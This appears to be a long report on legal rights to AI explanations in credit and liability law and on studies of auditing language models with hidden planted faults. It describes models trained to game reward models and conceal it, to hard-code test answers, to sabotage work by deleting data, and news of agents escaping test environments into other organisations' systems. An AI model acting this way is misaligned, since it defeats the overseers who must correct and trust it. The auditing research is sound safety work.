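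However, the GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, in many cases, the law also provides a right to human review of these decisions and a right to contest them. In 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score on which a lender relies heavily. The rule may still not cover a lender whose staff actually weigh the score against other evidence.

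### Article 86 and its uncertain start

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that an organisation based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human made the final choice. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

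It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Austrian Sozialministerium's manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the general starting date stayed the same, but the requirements for Annex III systems moved to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

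The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August. A lender could argue that its scoring system isn't legally high-risk yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections.

The lender has a better argument in the amended Article 111. For high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act covers their operators only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt nearly every private Annex III system now in use until someone redesigns it. But the legislators justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national oversight bodies were late, and a bank can tell a customer why it refused her without either. A court could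 reasonably rule for either side.

Even when a decision meets the conditions of Article 86, the article applies only if no other EU law provides the same right. Górski argues that for loans the relevant law is Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. That article covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result.

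BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues persuasively that the Vienna ruling should guide the interpretation of Article 86, since both concern whether a person can use an explanation to challenge a decision. BEUC also wants the explanation to help people spot other breaches of the Act, such as poor data or inadequate validation. Explaining those would go well beyond the main elements of one decision, and a bank that bought its scoring system may not know how the developer validated it. A regulator is better placed to demand the relevant records.

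### American credit notices

Lenders in the United States had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary says that the reasons must be the actual ones, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

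The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the rule, applied it to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to understand. It added that methods for explaining a finished model only approximate that model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In 2023 it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form when the true reason was different. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

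Circulars like these state the Bureau's interpretation of the law, and the Bureau can withdraw them without changing what lenders must do. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on either circular should check whether it has been withdrawn. The May withdrawal didn't change the duty to give specific, accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

### One refused loan

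Suppose a lender uses a scoring model that adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 600. An applicant gets 560. Because the model is a simple sum, the attribution for each factor is exactly her points minus the average points of a comparison group. Regulation B's commentary accepts comparison with all applicants, and also with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark:

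| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average near the pass mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 150 | 160 | −10 | 165 | −15 |
| Existing debt | 110 | 150 | −40 | 155 | −45 |
| Length of credit history | 120 | 170 | −50 | 125 | −5 |
| Payment record | 180 | 170 | +10 | 160 | +20 |
| Total | 560 | 650 | −90 | 605 | −45 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name the applicant's short credit history and debt under the first comparison, but her debt and income under the second. Both lists are accurate and lawful. As in the earlier Shapley example, the result depends on a choice that the method leaves open, and the applicant probably won't hear which comparison the lender chose.

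She can't learn from either list how to get the loan. If she gains 10 points for every 1,000 of debt she repays and 10 for every extra year of credit history, she could reach 600 by repaying 4,000 or by waiting four years. The Court of Justice thought that information like the first option might satisfy the GDPR. Finding that option requires a counterfactual search, or at least knowledge of how the points change.

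Now suppose that the lender sends scores between 550 and 599 to a loan officer, who turns her down because she has been self-employed for only three months. That fact never entered the model, so no attribution can include it. The rules treat the case differently:

| Rule | What she must be told | What the attribution leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal reasons, drawn from both the score and the officer's review | Her recent self-employment |
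| GDPR, if the officer had merely followed the score | How the lender used her data to reach the result, in plain language | How a change in her data would have changed the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision | What the officer did with the score |
| Article 86, where it applies | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | That a person decides cases in this range |

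In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to find the methods that best suit these duties. They decided which properties each article requires and rated ten methods on them. For Article 86, they looked for faithful, stable and short explanations. SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values, scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, at 0.68. Tools that search for counterfactuals lost points because they can give a different answer on each run.

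The researchers based the ratings on their reading of the literature, revising a first draft by ChatGPT, and they warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The loan example also suggests a problem with the ranking. SHAP gets the maximum score for leaving out false factors and including true ones, yet two correct attributions can give different main reasons in a notice. A counterfactual that varies between runs may still be more useful to the applicant if each version is true and she can act on it.

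Górski thinks the technical approach gives consumers the wrong kind of explanation, and that a bank should justify a refusal as a judge justifies a ruling, with an argument from the law, the contract and the applicant's circumstances. This would be easier to read than a table of weights, but a bank could write an excellent justification for a decision its model made on other grounds. Górski wants legal justification as well as technical explanation, which is safer because someone can compare the two. Regulation B provides similar protection because it requires the actual reasons.

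### Claims for damage

A person injured by an AI product may not care exactly how the model produced its answer, but she has to prove enough about that process to win compensation. The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats software as a product and makes that proof easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

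Older products stay under the previous rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. That could matter a great deal for chatbots, which developers update constantly. EU countries also have to write the directive into national law. In autumn 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation.

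The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains. The directive helps with the first and last of these. For the customer whose pharmacy assistant told her to double her dose of painkillers, a claim might go like this:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the transcript and her hospital records.
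2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which could include test results, logs and earlier complaints. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If it does comply but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever of these she could not prove.
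5. The company can try to rebut any presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists these presumptions and the access to evidence among the directive's main procedural changes.

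Under the presumptions, the claimant no longer loses merely because she lacks a technical explanation. The directive's preamble says that she doesn't have to explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. She might show that a defect is likely by rerunning her question and recording how often the assistant gives the dangerous answer.

An explanation of the model's internals then becomes more valuable to the company, because it needs to rebut the presumption and has the access to try. The court would still need to examine the evidence behind the explanation, as it would with any account from an interested party.

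None of this helps the refused borrower, because the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Financial loss or discrimination alone isn't enough. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some other kinds of claim easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

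### What courts have seen so far

American suits over harm from chatbots have mostly relied on conversations and company records. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in 2024, a mother alleged that a companion chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. She relied on his chats and the app's design. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the design. At that stage the judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so neither side had to prove anything about the model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

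The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* quotes his saved conversations and uses the company's safety data to allege that its moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. They also allege that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing to meet a release date. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the allegations are correct, the moderation records would be important evidence of what the company's systems had detected, and reading the model's activations would add little on that point.

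No well-known ruling in these suits has admitted or weighed an analysis of a language model's internals. Courts have come closer to doing so with simpler scoring systems. The expert in Vienna asked for a formula and the values it assigned, which together would have shown the whole calculation. Górski points to a US case, *Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court accepted the use of a secret commercial risk score in sentencing because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence.

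A litigant will probably offer a court an analysis of a model's activations eventually. In US federal courts, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. An expert using a deception probe would find these questions hard to answer, because researchers have mostly measured such probes on models they built themselves. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions would be even harder to defend if they were the only evidence, because they sometimes include invented details. Steering experiments with random directions as controls would be easier to defend. Rerunning the original conversation a few hundred times would be easier still, provided the company had kept that version of the model.

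### The Commission's inquiries

Regulators can demand explanations without waiting for an injured person to sue. The July 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the AI Act, order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" where it supervises them. It can also make companies preserve data and documents, enter their premises, and question their staff and record the answers. A company that supplies misleading information risks a fine. These powers give the AI Office much of what a voluntary evaluator lacks, including the ability to ask employees why they made a decision. For general-purpose models, as distinct from the products built on them, the Act separately lets the Commission request documentation and run its own evaluations.

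The first big test may involve the incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

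The Act exempts some research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to use the Act to make the companies explain what happened during those tests, even though the agents reached other people's real systems.

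## Whether explanations help auditors find hidden faults

An auditor with full access to a model, whether by law or by agreement, still has to decide how to use it. They can study the activations, or they can spend the same hours asking the model more questions. The choice depends on the marginal value of the internal tools:

marginal value = P(finding the fault with the tool) − P(finding it without the tool), at equal total cost

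A tool that works well alone may add little to the tools auditors already use. Suppose auditors find 40 of 100 hidden faults by chatting with the model, and 30 using only a sparse autoencoder. If 25 faults appear in both sets, auditors using both methods would find at most 45, and possibly fewer, because time spent reading the autoencoder's features leaves less time to chat.

To measure whether explanations help auditors find faults, researchers need to know which faults a model has. Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's faults, so when an auditor finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether the auditor missed a fault or there was nothing to find. Researchers therefore train a known fault into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how many find it with each set of tools. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that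 biologists study as stand-ins for other animals.

Planting a fault doesn't by itself make the comparison fair. If the model confesses when someone asks a simple question, an auditor with an expensive internal tool will succeed and the tool may get the credit. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put a limit on how much credit a tool can deserve. For an auditor trying to predict a model's yes-or-no answers,

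0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(½ I)

Here, I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's earlier answers and explanations. If I is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the tool can add at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanations are already complete and true, I is zero and no internal tool can help.

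The gain can't be negative in this formula because a perfect auditor would ignore useless output. Real auditors are often influenced by it, and some tools have made them do worse.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and answers that don't tell people to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so. Auditors had to find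 the aim behind the model's habits, not just the habits themselves.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

The result shows that deeper access can matter, but it doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the teams that had the weights also had the data. A later experiment replaced the human teams with AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the invented study. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.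 An auditor who has the documents could search them directly.

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, did better on this point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on general text that excluded the incriminating documents. They gave it to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the original game. Agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without access to the training data. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

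This is the strongest result for an internal tool on this model, but it covers only one model. The tool also started as a copy of that model, so it inherited some knowledge of the invented study, and its explanations may reflect that knowledge as well as the activations. The result also depended on the layer, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which one to choose. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, whereas one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through named individual biases but not the aim that connected them.

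### Fifty-six models and one investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (February 2026) tested tools on a much larger set of targets. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only on certain subjects, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or with certain users, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

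The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4, whose role the trained model then had to play. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the other, KTO, also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two suppression methods produced 56 models.

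The auditor was an investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always set the target's instructions and chat with it, and in most conditions it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set.

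| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling with automatically varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatically varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three without the automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
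| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user-turn sampling, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's reply. All three take the target out of the role in which it learned to keep its secret. They helped only when an auxiliary model wrote a wide range of prompts for them and returned all the results to the agent.

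User-turn sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic, for example. When the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The agent rarely found it with chat alone, and none of the internal tools helped.

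There were five internal tools. Two were kinds of steering, one towards honesty and one towards the state the model is in when it starts to confess. The others were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

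| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than one point either way |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

Averaged over all four kinds of model, the internal tools gave roughly no improvement over chat alone, largely because honesty steering lowered the average. Without it, the other four tools would average about three points above chat. The best two, activation oracles and steering towards confession, each beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, which could easily happen by chance.

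The prompting tools didn't work well on every kind of model either. Text completion with varied prompts found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two kinds of model trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest models, which were trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

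Three features of the design make these numbers a limited measure of marginal value. The agent's 25,000 tokens didn't include the work of the auxiliary model that wrote the varied prompts, so the comparison didn't hold compute equal. Allowing ten guesses was also generous, since a real auditor with ten suspicions has to investigate all of them. And every target had a planted fault, so the benchmark couldn't measure how often a tool leads an auditor to report a fault in a sound model. False positives of this kind were the main problem in the UK AI Security Institute's game on deliberate underperformance.

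### Why good evidence goes unused

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues had checked whether the output of each tool contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. The gap is easier to see as a product:

P(success through the tool) = P(the agent uses it) × P(it produces evidence) × P(the agent draws the right conclusion)

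If an agent uses a tool in 40% of runs, the tool produces evidence in 90% of those runs, and the agent interprets that evidence correctly half the time, then the agent correctly interprets evidence from the tool in 18% of all runs. A test of the tool alone would give a figure of 90%.

The agent in AuditBench often used its tools poorly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. The automatic prompts largely solved this problem by making these choices for the agent.

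Some tools distracted the agent from work it did well without them. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs its questions followed up possible faults that Petri had flagged. This helped with some faults. The agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. Honesty steering hurt the agent's performance more because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those.

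Even clear evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right idea. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder produced a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became wildly enthusiastic as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

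The same thing can happen without any internal tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of Anthropic's own behavioural audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of the variants to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data. The automated auditor's report and average scores identified only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage by the other two, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. If 20 conversations out of 2,100 get the maximum score of 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.08.

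A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor identified two more saboteurs by reading the evidence better, without a new tool for producing evidence. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and some stated their goal outright in their reasoning.

### Better versions of the same tools

A tool that performs poorly in one version can perform well in another. Honesty steering looked harmful in *AuditBench*, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt version with a different steering rule and new examples for finding the honesty direction. On the AuditBench models trained on documents, agents found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs with the rebuilt tool, compared with 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% with no steering.

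That very large gain puts an internal tool roughly level with the best prompting tool on the same models. However, the comparison covers only the easier half of the benchmark and leaves out the models trained on conversations, where almost every other tool had failed.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests of whether these tools can reveal knowledge a model is withholding, show whether a hint misled it, or detect when it invents something without saying so. They got better results by giving the tool activations from several layers and positions at once, and they also reduced the number of false claims in its output. But they found that long training can make the tool worse at some of these tasks, even though every score improves early on. A developer who keeps training one and tracks only how well it reconstructs activations could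 therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

### Internal tools against simple baselines

In *AuditBench* the agent chose what to do with each tool, so a poor result could come from the agent's choices rather than the tool. Zhong and colleagues removed most of that freedom. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it using only the year and horsepower. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on facts they didn't use.

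The auditor, another language model, saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool. From these, it wrote down its guess at the rule behind those decisions, and a separate model applied that rule to 90 new cases.

For the truthful models, asking the model for an explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool. For the others, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and a method that traces connections between features gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the variation in the weaker tools' scores reflected which facts were in the input and their values. A feature for "red" may be active whenever the car is red, even if colour doesn't affect the model's decision. Gradients track how the input affects the decision, which is closer to what the auditor wants to know.

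The simplest internal method did best, but only by a small margin and only when the model did not explain its own behaviour. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements on that method. In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current methods of studying a model's internals can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

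Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had already changed direction because of comparisons like these. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, at first trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. The team learned little until it began asking what people could do with them. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, the autoencoders did worse than probes and steering vectors, which are far simpler. The autoencoders did well when researchers had no idea what was going on and needed suggestions.

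In one AuditBench case, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because features about governance gave it the idea of asking about policy. Other tools helped it more. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with automatically varied prefilling.

### Access, usefulness and understanding

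These results count less than they seem to against Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument that rigorous audits need white-box access, because an auditor with the weights can do more than use interpretability tools. The auditor can also train the model further, which worked best in the game on deliberate underperformance. Sheshadri and colleagues class the three most successful tools in *AuditBench* as black-box, but these tools need more access than an ordinary chat product offers. The auditor has to be able to write part of the model's reply, have the model write the user's turn, or remove the chat format. A developer could allow all of that without releasing any weights.

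The experiments undermine the assumption that auditors with white-box access will find more faults by reading a model's activations. In a short audit of a model that responds freely, trying varied prompts currently looks like a better use of effort. White-box access is easier to justify as a way to train the model further, use its gradients, and let outsiders improve the tools.

Nanda would settle such questions by experiment. He thinks researchers should choose a task they can measure today that resembles the problem they eventually want to solve, then see whether the tool beats simple methods. He warns that researchers fool themselves very easily without this check. He likes the example of steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising that it was being tested, which needed no detailed account of the network.

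The older goal was to understand a network almost completely, so that someone could say there was no deception in it. Nanda considers this too narrow a goal for the field. But it addresses a need that practical tasks can't, since a tool that finds 58% of planted faults gives an auditor no basis for saying that a model has none. No one has come close to a complete account of a large language model, though, so for now this goal doesn't give an auditor that basis either. A practical task can also stop resembling the real problem without anyone noticing, and a tool that keeps improving on the task will then look better than it is.

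Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that developers under time pressure, with AI writing the paperwork, can produce a convincing safety argument that nobody involved really understands. They propose that the person who has to approve a system sign a statement claiming to understand the decision, the way it has been framed, the system in its setting and the argument that the system is safe. Assessors would test whether the person can explain each of these, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. In the statement, the person would also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

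Barrett and colleagues' method requires a different kind of understanding from the one interpretability researchers seek. A manager could pass its tests without knowing anything about activations, while a team that understood much of a network's internals could still approve a system for bad reasons. The method is relevant to the marginal value of explanations because evidence from *AuditBench* and from Anthropic's saboteurs suggests that auditors often miss faults a tool has revealed, because they don't draw the right conclusion. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but didn't give them to anyone, so there is no evidence yet that passing them leads to better decisions.

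### How far planted faults resemble real ones

All of the success rates depend on the planted faults being a fair sample of those auditors will meet, and several studies in 2026 gave reasons to doubt that. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven methods to train in each quirk, adjusting the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirk from the models' activations, using four internal tools.

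The tools' success varied widely between versions of a model that behaved almost identically. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. When they instead mixed the fault into the original developers' own training data, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, the tools often did worse. They did much worse still on models that had learned the fault by imitating another model's answers. On this evidence, success rates on conventionally planted faults overstate how well internal tools would find real ones.

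Careless planting can also make internal tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the training had damaged them, leaving only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality and 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. They then retrained the models with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Hidden rules became easier to read with the logit lens in the models that regained the most general ability. The damage also makes prompting, the simple baseline, look weaker than it would on an undamaged model, because a model that has learned to output only "yes" or "no" can't explain itself when an auditor asks.

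Their remedy is to blend the trained model back towards the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the model has the whole fault and all the damage, and at q = 0 it has neither. Researchers hope that a value in between will keep the fault and remove most of the damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace used this method to plant biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. A real medical model might well learn a bias like that from its data, so planting one makes a better test than planting a fixation on submarines.

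Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied existing models without planting faults in them. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator pick out odd behaviour and experiment with the prompt until it found a cause. For instance, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B said that a function called randomNum(max, min) returned values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it.

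This produced thousands of questions with known answers, of the form "would this edit change the behaviour?" Karvonen and colleagues gave these questions to an agent that could see the conversation, with or without help from activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after another model spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. Several of the researchers had helped to build natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

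Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because they often show up in the activations as a concept that doesn't belong there, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can find them by looking for whatever is out of place. The cause of a natural fault is usually something in the prompt, like the name "max", which any tool will report along with everything else in the prompt. The auditor still needs to know that this particular item caused the mistake. When the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly reported this in only 0.6% of cases.

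The agent wasn't allowed to edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would have revealed the answer, so the result covers only tools that read activations. Outside the experiment, an auditor would make the edit. A full investigation of that kind cost $1 to $2, which is a hard baseline for any internal tool to beat. But prompt edits can't settle every question. For example, no edit cleanly removes a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, and developers have been using internal tools for questions like this.

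The models in these studies are also far from the frontier. Llama 3.3 70B dates from 2024, and most of the others are much smaller. Only the Anthropic saboteurs came from a model that was recently among the best, and they did not try to hide. A more capable target might conceal a fault better than any model in *AuditBench*. The investigators will improve too. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may need less help to use their tools, which could make tools that failed when Claude Haiku 4.5 used them more useful.

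## Whether explanations help people judge AI decisions

An auditor can spend days on one model and try several tools. A doctor with a waiting patient, or someone asking a chatbot a question, usually has a few minutes and a single explanation. Whether it helps them depends partly on what counts as help. Suppose an AI system tells a doctor that a patient probably has pneumonia and highlights part of the chest X-ray. Researchers could look for any of four results:

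| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The doctor likes the explanation | Her ratings of trust, clarity or satisfaction |
| She can predict the model | Her guesses about its output for other patients |
| She makes better decisions | Her share of correct diagnoses with and without the explanation |
| Someone can contest a wrong decision | The share of wrong decisions that people challenge and get reversed |

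People often like explanations that barely improve their decisions. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for trust and understandability. In another, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The additional gain with the heatmap was small enough to be due to chance.

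Understanding a model doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a language model turned tables of feature attributions into short stories. Readers found the stories more convincing than the tables and understood the explained model's reasoning much better, but the stories didn't affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

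### Hidden shortcuts and a biased model

Two older experiments tested whether explanations help people notice that a model is faulty. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a text tag or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw heatmaps, others influential training examples, and others scores for how much the prediction depended on named concepts. A control group saw only the predictions.

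When participants had no warning about possible irrelevant cues, their median rating of the faulty classifier was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations may have made people hesitate, but a 3 is not a rejection, and people who saw training examples also gave the sound classifier a 3. When the researchers warned participants about the cues, the faulty classifier's rating fell to 2 only with concept scores. Concept scores require someone to name a concept before testing for it, so they suit faults that people already suspect.

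*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, using a new measure to argue that some methods may reveal unknown cues. However, the measure compares explanations of sound and faulty models, and users might not notice the differences it detects.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and their accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points:

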